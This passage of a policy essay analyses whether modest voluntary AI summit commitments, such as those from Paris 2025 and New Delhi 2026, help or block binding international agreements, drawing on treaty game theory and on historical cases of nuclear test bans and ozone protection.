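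This is probably the best theoretical argument for modest terms, but it is weaker for AI than for the climate. It assumes that states are identical and that when one leaves, the others relax their efforts. Harstad points out that the gain also depends on how many relevant countries have yet to be persuaded, and on how many would have joined a strict agreement anyway. Very few countries have companies that build frontier models, so weaker terms can add few signatures that matter.

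Barrett (2018) also concluded that a "broad but shallow" treaty can be better than a "narrow but deep" one. But full membership doesn't end free riding, because states can all promise too little, as he explained in an earlier article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. When 195 states adopted the Paris climate agreement, Barrett (2015) asked in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* whether they had agreed only because it required so little of them.

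Tougher penalties could hold a larger group together, but a penalty such as a trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so the threat becomes less credible as the penalty grows. Barrett concluded that cooperation is often hardest where the most is at stake, because those cases need the largest penalties.

He thought that getting states to join and stay was the main problem, since a penalty large enough to deter a member from leaving would also deter smaller breaches. Harstad considers compliance harder. Other states scale back their efforts from the start if a state never joins, but a member that cheats in secret benefits from their full efforts until they find out. For limits on AI training, Harstad's concern seems more serious, because a developer might finish a secret training run before anyone detected it.

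### Letting states take on different duties

Some of this conflict between depth and participation may come from assuming that every member must do the same thing. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, began with eleven states, ranked by willingness, voting on one policy for all of them. The majority chooses the sixth state's preferred policy. If the five most willing states form their own group, they choose the third state's preferred policy, which is stricter. Once each state can have its own target, including a reluctant member need not weaken the targets of the others.

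Gilligan worked through a case with five states that pollute a shared environment. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four brings the total down to about 3.5. If the fifth joins on easier terms, cutting from 2 to 1.34, the total falls to about 2.2. Three of the original four now emit 0.11 each instead of 0.33, because they get something in return for deeper cuts. The fourth, which proposes the treaty and can claim better terms for itself, emits slightly more than it did under the four-state treaty.

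An important limit of this model, which Gilligan acknowledged, is that any invited state can block the treaty by refusing, so no state can refuse and still benefit while the others go ahead. But the fifth state would prefer to stay outside a treaty among the other four. The model shows that variety among members need not make a treaty shallow, but it leaves out the free riding that kept the group of ten states down to four.

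Some AI agreements could work with different duties for different countries. Countries with frontier developers might accept rules on testing and reporting, while others paid for inspectors or refused to host data centres for companies that avoided the rules. This approach would not work for a ban on dangerous systems, because anyone who wanted to build one would likely go to a country with a looser limit. The most reluctant governments also include those whose restraint matters most. Easing the terms for a country with a small AI industry would weaken an agreement only slightly, but easing them for the United States could remove most of the agreement's effect.

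In trade, the conflict between strict terms and wide membership may depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that it appears in the first agreement among a group of states, because large groups want more varied things, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. Governments have not yet concluded a first AI agreement with any depth.

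### What the record of environmental treaties shows

Whether strict terms put states off is partly an empirical question. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 environmental treaties by 2006. They compared treaties with and without particular features, allowing for each treaty's age and subject.

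| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | No clear difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Technical or financial aid for any member | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Numerical targets discouraged countries from joining, as the theory predicts, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members. A host could take this as a reason to add checks to a modest commitment instead of assuming they would deter governments.

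The finding on enforcement is less reassuring than it looks, because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause, and they acknowledged that most such clauses may be little more than nominal. Governments have no reason to stay out of a treaty over a penalty they never expect anyone to impose. The data also exclude failed negotiations, including any that failed because somebody insisted on real penalties.

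The huge figure for aid to developing countries probably exaggerates its effect. Some of the treaties, such as one on the transport of animals, have mainly European members and would have attracted few developing countries with or without aid. The smaller figure for general aid is more plausible, and it suggests that help with computing power or training could bring many governments into an AI agreement. But the count gives every ratification the same weight, so fifty new members without frontier developers would raise it a lot while doing little to limit the most capable models.

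### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 was weak on safety, and the United States and Britain still declined to sign it. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a digital trade initiative led by the UN's trade and development body, called the text a deliberate reduction in ambition. It observed that the signatories merely "noted" the voluntary safety commitments from earlier summits, which in diplomatic language is almost the same as ignoring them.

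The two governments probably had different reasons. The commentary suggests that the Trump administration disliked the statement's emphasis on the public good and a stronger role for the UN. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask who would benefit. Britain had built much of its AI diplomacy around safety, which the French hosts had pushed aside. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

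Underdal's law does not fit the Paris summit well. As Hovi and Sprinz explain, it places all possible texts on a single scale from less to more ambitious, so a host can always win over a reluctant party by making the text less ambitious. In Paris, removing the passages on the UN might have pleased Washington without satisfying London. London might have been pleased by stronger language on security, but that could have put off others.

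A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Its wording differs from the Paris text on several points that had divided governments.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | A bare mention of earlier voluntary commitments | A remark that understanding security aspects "remains important", and support for "industry-led voluntary measures" |
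| United Nations | References to its Global Digital Compact and to major UN meetings | Little about UN-led work on AI |
| Market power | A call for "avoiding market concentration" | No acknowledgement that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power and expertise |
| Energy | An emphasis on "energy-friendly AI" | An emphasis on "energy-efficient AI systems" |

The passages most likely to have annoyed the United States in Paris had shrunk or disappeared, and this time it signed. Underdal's law would predict this outcome for a party the host could not do without. But relations between the American and Indian governments may also have contributed. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, which Nolan took as a sign that those relations were improving after a period of friction.

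The researcher Marília Maciel saw the cautious wording as a retreat from "even modest collective ambition", according to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*. Supporters of modest commitments can reply that getting Washington and Beijing to endorse the same text was an achievement after Paris. Both judgements are reasonable. The declaration has very broad participation but almost no depth, like the weak measure that all ten states would have adopted anyway. The companies' separate promises in New Delhi placed no duties on governments. Any value the declaration turns out to have will come from what it leads to.

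### When even a voluntary text loses the main powers

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), deals with military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a short "call to action". At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

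None of these texts was legally binding. They became more specific as the series went on, which may have discouraged some countries from signing, though strained relations between Washington and its European allies probably contributed in 2026. The American government refused the military text in early February and accepted the New Delhi declaration about two weeks later. It was therefore willing to sign some texts about AI, and its decision apparently depended on the content, the setting or both.

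These refusals show that signing can have political drawbacks even when the text creates no legal duty. A government may worry that officials will cite the text against it later, or that a rival will use it to set the terms of the next negotiation. It may also not want to give the host a success. In the ten-state example, a political drawback of this kind greater than 0.1 would make the weak measure unattractive to a state acting alone. A host who weakens the text to gain signatures can therefore end up with a weak text and few signatures.

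### The case for smaller groups

Some people conclude that large summits are the wrong place to negotiate. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, argued that the summit was too crowded and had too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It said solutions were more likely to come from smaller expert or regional meetings, where participants could test ideas and build trust before taking the ideas to a larger gathering, an approach it called "splintering to scale". It named Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland as possible champions, and suggested that scientist-led work such as the International AI Safety Report could make the subject less political.

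A small group can exclude a government that only wants to weaken the text, and it can work on one problem at a time. Its members don't need a great power's permission to develop a common test or a procedure for handling an AI emergency, and later negotiators can use that work as a starting point.

It is less clear that starting with few members helps an agreement reach deep commitments. In later work Downs and colleagues argued that it does, but Gilligan pointed out that some of the most important postwar institutions began with a broad membership. The International Monetary Fund opened with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies at the time. The Montreal Protocol came into force with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals.

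A group of middle powers would leave out the United States and China. Chatham House conceded that many international efforts are a "non-starter" without those two countries, because their companies are the ones racing to build the most powerful models.

Suppose that adoption by two of the ten states now accounts for 90% of both the costs and the benefits of the strict measure, and adoption by the other eight accounts for the rest in equal shares. If only the eight adopt it, the total gain is 13.5, a tenth of what all ten could achieve. If only the two adopt it, the total gain is 121.5, but each of them bears a cost of 29.25 for a benefit of 18, so neither has a reason to go ahead. The other eight would gain 18 each, so they could cover the two states' combined loss of 22.5 and still be far better off.

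It may be more useful for the middle powers to consider what they can offer or withhold. Some make equipment that the AI industry depends on, and many are valuable markets. They could require certain tests before a company sells a model to their citizens, which would affect American and Chinese developers even if neither government signed anything. But a developer could comply for the models it sells there and still train something more dangerous at home. A country that shut out the best models would also deprive its own businesses of them, the weakness Barrett identified in trade sanctions generally.

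Research on climate negotiations also supports choosing members by their share of the problem. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reported that talks among the twenty or so largest emitters would help, even if they ended in two or three competing treaties, but that splitting the UN talks into smaller blocs would not. The equivalent group for frontier AI is much smaller, and its core is the United States and China.

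In theory, an agreement works best between two parties. If both are patient enough and expect to keep dealing with each other, the threat to stop cooperating can sustain even full cooperation. Barrett explains that this may fail with three or more, because members who have been cheated can be tempted to renegotiate instead of carrying out the punishment. The United States and China have so far used this advantage only for their narrow deal on AI incidents. A deal between the two would also have to address developers in other countries before they caught up, which would require those countries' governments.

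## How a small commitment can help or block a larger one

A summit text that requires almost nothing can still matter if it changes what governments do next. It may affect what they believe about a danger, whether they trust one another, who has a job or a market to protect, and what voters demand. Any of these changes can make a stricter agreement more or less likely.

### How small steps build up

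Governments that disagree about the size of a danger will struggle to agree on a limit. Suppose a limit on some kind of AI would cost a country $2 billion a year and protect it from an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. If its government puts the chance of the accident at 1% a year, the protection is worth $1 billion a year and it refuses, but at 3% the protection is worth $3 billion and it signs. A joint scientific report, like the one governments commissioned at Bletchley, could raise the government's estimate from 1% to 3% without anyone offering it a concession. Good evidence could also lower the estimate, and then the government would be right to go no further than the report.

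Small agreements also let governments test each other at little risk. If a country shares a report of a minor incident and a rival uses it for propaganda, the country has lost little and knows not to share anything more sensitive. If the rival replies with a report of its own, both can risk more next time. But this works only if keeping the promise takes some sacrifice, since a government reveals very little by keeping an easy one.

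Some commitments create organisations that outlast the ministers who signed them. The staff of a testing institute learn which powers they lack, and can help draft a law when a minister asks for one. Companies can acquire a stake too, since a developer that spends $20 million on testing each model has a reason to want its competitors to spend the same. Political scientists call such developments path-dependent, meaning that each step makes it easier to continue and harder to turn back. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, an article on problems such as climate change, argues that several small policies can have large effects if they start path-dependent processes and gradually cover more people.

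A written standard can help because legislators seldom have time to invent technical rules. The Seoul commitments contain a usable description of a safety framework, and some legislators have since required similar documents by law. The political scientist Johannes Urpelainen (2009) argues in *All or Nothing*, a dissertation on failed compromises, that once countries have built regulators and industries around incompatible rules, changing them becomes more expensive every year. Governments can avoid this by agreeing on standards early, while their own rules are still new. Compatible rules then tend to last, because a country that has organised its own system around them finds it expensive to leave.

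Urpelainen's main case is the talks on chemicals at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments agreed to accept one another's test data, but failed to agree to accept one another's procedures for companies that want to make or sell a chemical. Urpelainen attributes the difference to how entrenched incompatible national rules already were.

An early standard can still be a bad one, especially if negotiators settle on a midpoint between their positions. In Urpelainen's simplest illustration, each of two states gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, but an even compromise gives each only 0.25. Tossing a coin to decide the winner would give each 0.5 on average. Two countries with different tests for AI models might also do better to adopt either test than to blend them into one that suits neither.

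### How small steps get in the way

Leaders can take credit for a declaration at once, whereas a binding agreement takes years and a successor may get the credit. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, warned of a "governance spectacle" in which symbolic gestures obscure the need for enforceable rules. Csernatoni still considered voluntary commitments crucial in the early stages of regulating a new technology, and wanted summits to be "launchpads" for binding agreements. The article appeared eleven months after Bletchley, when governments would hardly have finished a treaty even with strong momentum, so the lack of one was weak evidence that declarations were taking its place.

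Companies can use a promise to weaken the demand for regulation. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a contest between a company and activists, with and without a public regulator. When a regulator is present, the company restrains itself to pre-empt public rules, and activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the company, because activists will keep up a costly boycott in the hope of winning it. This suggests that AI companies' promises are most likely to replace a law where a government is seriously considering one. No international regulator for frontier AI exists, but a company that makes a promise at a summit may be trying to prevent legislation at home.

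A low standard can also lead careful companies to do less. Suppose three companies test each new model for ten weeks and two don't test at all, so the average is six weeks. If a common standard of two weeks changes only the two companies that weren't testing, the average rises to 6.8 weeks. If the other three decide that two weeks is now enough, the average falls to two weeks, a drop of two thirds, even though every company complies with the standard.

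Small commitments also take up officials' limited time. Each new initiative needs people to attend its meetings and write its reports, often the same people who would have to negotiate a treaty. Csernatoni, who gave twenty examples of principles, laws, codes, frameworks and standards for AI, raised a different concern, that companies would pick the voluntary ones they liked.

Mark Brakel complained that the gravest risks never reached the official outcome in New Delhi. His complaint is partly about what gets officials' attention. If those preparing for Geneva begin with that outcome, they will have wording on usage data and languages to build on, but nothing comparable on loss of control. Some policymakers saw New Delhi as continuing a shift from governance to commerce that began in Paris, according to Nolan, and the event often felt like a trade fair. But Brakel's complaint doesn't show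 that the small promises displaced larger ones, because the host might have left out the same risks even if the companies had promised nothing.

Stuart Russell hoped that the companies' promises would be "the beginning of a process leading to binding international agreements". It is not obvious how these promises would lead to such agreements. The companies agreed to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers could understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity, and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultural settings. The data could give governments shared facts about employment, and the testing could give more countries experience in evaluating models, but neither would reveal much about whether a model might escape human control. Russell's hope therefore seems to depend more on governments continuing to meet than on what the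 companies promised.

### When it makes sense to start small

Urpelainen (2013), in *A model of dynamic climate governance*, argued for small steps under the slogan "dream big, win small". The model assumes that global warming is too complex to be solved immediately under current politics. Governments should therefore choose feasible "small wins" that build the technology and political support for a more ambitious agreement later. The "big dream" of a complete agreement helps policymakers in different countries, and at different times, choose steps that fit together. Urpelainen applied the idea to technology agreements and to climate finance for poorer countries.

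The advice to start with small commitments assumes that governments won't yet accept a full agreement. If they would, a series of small wins only delays it. The advice also fails if the wins build nothing that a later agreement could use, which is a risk with declarations that come with no money, staff or data. Timing is also a problem for AI, because someone who expects an uncontrollable system within three years can't plan on a long series of annual summits.

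*Domestic reform as a rationale for gradualism in international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2011) uses a formal model to explain how one step can make the next worthwhile. In the model, states can carry out reforms at home that reduce what they would lose by cooperating later. Suppose each of two countries would lose 10 a year by limiting its own AI development and gain 8 a year if the other did the same. Neither wants the deal, because each would be worse off by 2 a year. If each first spends 4 on inspectors and on helping its companies adapt, its annual loss from the limit falls from 10 to 5. Each then gains 3 a year from the deal and recovers the 4 it spent during the second year.

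The danger is that one country reforms and the other does not. If the reformer's companies have moved successfully into safer products, the reformer may now lose money by abandoning the limit. Its threat to do so is then no longer convincing, and the other country can ignore its side of the bargain while still collecting its 8 a year. Urpelainen found that cheating at the reform stage is especially harmful for this reason. States reform further and faster when they have more power to enforce the agreement together, or when there are fewer of them. A small group of countries with frontier developers should therefore find it easier to take large steps than the ninety or so countries that endorse a summit declaration, provided its members can punish one another.

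Some work on climate agreements also favours building up slowly. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* concludes that strong enforcement is probably not politically feasible in talks that include all the key emitters, but becomes more likely with a gradual approach. A Stanley Foundation brief on the Paris climate conference recommended dividing the problem into parts for small groups of countries to work on. Both proposals still need a second step, which may never come if the members of a small group are content with what they have.

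### Why politicians may want a weak treaty

A government might prefer a treaty that its successors can break. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models a government that negotiates an environmental treaty with a foreign country and then faces an election. The winner decides whether to comply or accept a penalty. In the model, a treaty is "strong" if either political party would comply and "weak" if only one would. "Weak" refers to the chance of compliance, so a weak treaty can contain very large promises.

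Suppose the typical voter thinks complying would cost the country a net 6. The green party, which cares more about the environment, puts the cost at 4, and the brown party at 8. Each party complies only if the penalty is larger than the cost as it sees it.

| Penalty for breaking the treaty | If the greens win | If the browns win | Party the typical voter prefers on this issue |
|---|---|---|---|
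| 3 | They break it | They break it | Neither |
| 5 | They comply | They break it | Browns, since paying 5 is better than complying at 6 |
| 7 | They comply | They break it | Greens, since complying at 6 is better than paying 7 |
| 9 | They comply | They comply | Neither |

To win re-election, a green government will choose a penalty of 7 and a brown government will choose 5. Neither wants a penalty of 9, because voters have no reason to prefer the governing party if both parties would keep the treaty. Battaglini told Newswise that weaker agreements tempt politicians because they are "politically more convenient".

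The prediction reverses when politicians care less about staying in office, or when voters mostly decide on other issues. The government then signs a strong treaty if the benefit to the foreign country exceeds the loss as the governing party sees it, and otherwise signs nothing. Strong treaties also become more likely if penalties hurt the country that imposes them, because no one has to impose penalties when everyone keeps the treaty. A wider gap between the opposition and the typical voter makes a weak treaty more likely.

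Battaglini and Harstad then let the government choose how much to promise. Governments that badly want to be re-elected promise more than they otherwise would, partly to make up for the chance that a successor will do less. Their examples include the Kyoto climate talks, where American negotiators planned to hold emissions at the 1990 level until Vice-President Al Gore took charge and pushed for a 7% cut. The United States never ratified the agreement. Ambitious wording at a summit is therefore poor evidence that a government intends to be bound.

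Public shaming may not solve the problem either. In a version of the model where governments can invest in technology that makes compliance cheaper, a government that wants a weak treaty invests less when the penalty for breaking the treaty rises, so compliance stays the same.

The model has one treaty and one election, so it can't predict whether a weak treaty will lead to a strong one. But it implies that a government has a motive to resist later improvements, because a treaty that both parties would keep no longer helps it win. For AI, this motive should be weak as long as few people vote on the subject, but it would grow if AI became a major issue on which the parties disagreed. Most summit declarations aren't even weak treaties in this sense, because they contain nothing a new government would need to break.

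### What the experiments found

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used survey experiments to test whether a small measure reduces people's desire for a larger one. They surveyed voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation. In all three groups, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made people less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

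That last finding points to a trade-off for anyone organising company promises at a summit. Getting every developer to join makes a promise more useful, but it probably also makes it a more convincing substitute for a law.

However, Dana and Nadler found in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that announcements by companies could increase public support for legislation. Their two studies covered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and the effect varied with people's political orientation. People may take a company's action as a sign that the problem is under control, or as a sign that it is serious enough to need a law.

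In another set of experiments, published in 2019, researchers asked people to imagine that they were policymakers who could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also choose a milder policy, a "nudge" that steers people without forcing them. It would require electricity suppliers to put households on a renewable energy plan unless the households opted out. In some of the experiments everyone considered both policies, but the order varied.

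| Comparison | People | Support for the tax alone or asked about first | Support with the nudge available or asked about first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge available or not | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the same test | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, with the tax's cost to households spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Second test with the cost spelled out | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Same test, but with a nudge about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
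| Tax first or nudge first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Same test on graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |

The falls of nine and eight points in the two repeats could be due to chance, but the other falls are harder to explain that way. The pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so people were apparently not just reluctant to approve two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge either. The pattern also appeared when people chose between a pension nudge and higher social security contributions. Considering the nudge first reduced support for the higher contributions from 59% to 41%.

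Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The researchers suspected that people overestimate how well a painless policy works because they would like it to be enough. A final experiment tested ways to keep the nudge from lowering support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. It rose to 72% when the researchers explained that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions, and to 73% when they explained that the money from the tax could reduce other taxes. Support for the nudge barely changed.

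These results suggest that being honest about the limits of a small measure can prevent it from displacing a larger one. A summit host could apply this by announcing a company promise together with a plain account of the risks it doesn't address. Few hosts will want to do that on the last day, so critics like Brakel may have to give that account instead.

### From survey respondents to diplomats

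Expertise doesn't seem to make people much less susceptible to this effect. Government officials responded to voluntary programmes in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. In the carbon tax research, just over half of the public policy graduates who took part had held jobs that influenced policy, and the nudge reduced that group's support for both the carbon tax and the social security increase.

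Even so, answering a survey is very different from negotiating. The participants made a hypothetical choice in a few minutes, while a diplomat follows instructions, knows the weaknesses of the text in detail and will probably meet the same people again. The participants could also adopt the stricter policy by selecting it, which a negotiator often can't do. If no binding agreement is available this year, a voluntary one can't take its place, though it may reduce the pressure for a binding one next year.

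The experiments are more informative about the people diplomats answer to. If voters and campaigners lose interest after a summit, ministers have less reason to tell their officials to press for more. How much this matters depends on whether public opinion was already influencing the government's position on AI. A fifteen-point fall in public support could decide a close parliamentary vote but make no difference to a government that had already ruled out a treaty.

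Experiments of this kind are also much better at detecting substitution than momentum. A survey can record within minutes that someone feels less need for a tax, but not what happens when a new institute spends three years hiring engineers, or when companies that have paid for testing begin to want their rivals to pay too. The findings are good evidence that substitution can happen, but they can't establish that it outweighs these slower effects.

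### Signs that tell the two effects apart

How people use a modest agreement in the meantime is better evidence of whether it helps or blocks a strict one than whether a strict one eventually follows. An accident or a change of government could be the cause of a later strict agreement, and if none follows, it may never have had a chance.

| Where to look | Sign of momentum | Sign of substitution |
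|---|---|---|
| Debates on new laws | Supporters copy the commitment's wording and add penalties | Opponents cite the commitment as a reason not to legislate |
| Lobbying by companies that signed | They ask governments to bind their competitors too | They oppose any rule stricter than their own promise |
| Companies that already did more than they promised | They keep their stricter practices | They cut back to the agreed minimum |
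| Offices set up under the commitment | Governments give them more staff, money and powers | Governments shrink them or stop consulting them |
| Missed deadlines | Other parties object and demand a new date | Nobody mentions them |
| The next summit's text | Negotiators tighten the earlier promise | Negotiators repeat it, merely "note" it or drop it |
| Public opinion | People who have heard of the commitment want more | People who have heard of it think the problem is under control |

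Debates and lobbying are probably the most useful evidence of whether a small commitment helps or blocks a larger one, because they show how people use the commitment. But an opponent of regulation may cite a voluntary promise against a law they would have opposed anyway. It is stronger evidence if a legislator who used to support the law changes sides and gives the promise as the reason. The number of signatures and meetings is much less informative, since both can rise whether governments are working towards a treaty or avoiding one.

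Comparing subjects can help show whether a small commitment led to a larger one. If governments make a promise about testing models but none about preventing their theft, and two years later have passed strict laws only on testing, the promise may have contributed. But they may have chosen testing because it was already the easier subject, so it also helps to check how much support each law had before the summit.

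Signs that a small commitment is blocking a larger one can also appear sooner than signs that it is helping. A company can point a legislator to its promise within days, while an institute may need years to gain new powers, so an early check will tend to find more substitution than a later one. Both effects can occur at once, for example if a government doubles its testing institute's budget and shelves a bill on AI safety in the same month. An observer would then have to judge whether the larger institute is likely to do more for a future agreement than the shelved bill would have done.

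## What followed modest agreements on nuclear tests, ozone, climate and nuclear security

Governments have settled for modest agreements on nuclear tests, the ozone layer, the climate and the security of nuclear materials. They could accept each one because it left out the part they disagreed about. These agreements have had between sixteen and sixty-three years to lead to something stricter. Binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals followed within three years, but a complete ban on nuclear tests took another thirty-three years to write and is still not in force.

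### Nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of such explosions, in children's teeth, and fallout became a political issue in several countries. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on banning all tests. They stopped testing during the talks, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed.

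The talks stalled over inspections. Instruments could detect an underground explosion from far away but could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, so the American government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet government would accept no more than three. That summer, negotiators in Moscow dropped the proposed ban on underground tests and finished in under two weeks. Their treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country could detect without entering another's territory. Underground tests stayed legal as long as the radioactive debris did not cross a border.

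The three governments kept this promise, and the fallout shrank. France and China refused to sign and went on testing above ground until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The arms race appears to have continued underground, judging by the commonly cited counts of American and Soviet tests.

| | 1945–1962 | 1963–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| American tests | about 300 | about 730 |
| Soviet tests | about 220 | about 495 |
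| Average per year, both countries | 29 | 41 |

By this measure, the two countries tested more often after the treaty than before it. But in 1957, 1958, 1961 and 1962, the last four years before the treaty in which both of them tested, they averaged about 100 tests a year, which was higher than their long average before the treaty. Some of those tests were rushed through before or after a pause, so neither average is a good guide to what would have happened without a treaty.

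The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty probably made a complete ban on nuclear tests less urgent. American military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continue vigorously, and President Kennedy promised this to win the Senate's approval. Campaigners had drawn much of their support from parents worried about fallout, and their movement shrank after 1963. The treaty substituted for a complete ban gradually, by removing the harm that voters noticed while leaving weapons development in place. It did not replace one directly, because no complete ban was ready to sign that year.

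Five years after the 1963 test ban treaty, governments concluded a much more demanding agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The test ban may have helped by showing that the United States and the Soviet Union could make a deal on nuclear weapons and keep it.

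There are other good explanations for the later treaty, however. Both superpowers already wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and the UN General Assembly had called for a treaty against its spread in 1961, before the test ban existed. China's first test in October 1964 made the matter more urgent. The talks moved forward after the United States gave up a plan to share control of nuclear weapons with its allies. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also frightened both governments and could have led to both treaties. The test ban probably made the later treaty a little easier, but there is little reason to think it was necessary.

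A complete test ban took far longer. The preamble of the 1963 treaty stated the aim of ending all tests "for all time" but set no date or procedure. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but even that limit did not formally take effect until 1990. The states without nuclear weapons then gained some leverage, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to expire unless its members extended it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers accepted 1996 as the deadline for a complete test ban.

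India blocked the resulting text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, where it passed by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only after 44 listed states with nuclear reactors have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia had ratified but withdrew in 2023. A host who uses a vote to get around a veto can therefore still see the agreement blocked at ratification.

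In the 25 years after 1998, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon, so almost every state has followed the test-ban treaty even though it is not yet in force. Supporters credit the norm the treaty created and the worldwide network of monitoring stations built to enforce it. The end of the Cold War is at least as good an explanation, since Russia and the United States held their last tests in 1990 and 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began.

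### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) says the company presumably thought these conditions would never be met.

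By the early 1980s governments were discussing limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, which several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories were not close to reaching, so each side's proposal would have required more change from the other. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, which required countries to cooperate on research and exchange information but set no limits on any chemical. They also passed a resolution to continue talks, aiming for a protocol with limits by 1987.

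Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every southern spring. Their readings were so low that the scientists had first suspected their instruments. NASA's satellites had recorded the same low levels, but software had flagged them as errors and the data had sat in the archives for years. According to Third Bit, industry resistance collapsed within two years.

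The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In London in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and two years later brought the date forward to 1996. In 2016 they extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The world has now phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. The environmental lawyer Durwood Zaelke regards the original protocol and the 2016 amendment as proof that quick action on climate pollutants is possible. In *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, Zaelke (2026) calls such action a sprint, compared with the marathon of cutting carbon dioxide.

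The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica is the obvious alternative explanation for this success. If it was decisive, the Vienna Convention deserves little credit, because the discovery came later and did not result from it. But when governments signed in Montreal, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs were causing the hole, and aircraft were still collecting the crucial measurements that month. The evidence against CFCs therefore explains the tightening of 1990 better than it explains the first limits. The convention also meant that officials already had a working group and a target date when the alarming news arrived. Without them, governments would probably still have reached a treaty, perhaps a year or two later.

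Substitutes for CFCs mattered as much as science. In 1986 DuPont said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. The American government was under legal pressure to restrict CFCs at home, and American companies preferred an international rule that would also bind their European competitors. CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's sales, and the company could hope to earn more from the replacements. But companies had little reason to invest in substitutes until they expected limits, so the development of substitutes depended partly on the prospect of regulation.

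The trade measures discouraged countries from staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell to them, so a country outside the protocol risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. In the earlier example with ten states, outsiders did better than members because they enjoyed the benefits without contributing. The protocol made staying out worse than joining for any country that depended on trade in these chemicals.

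The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join. In 1990 rich countries created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing is strong evidence that they joined because of the fund, especially as both governments had asked for it.

### Climate

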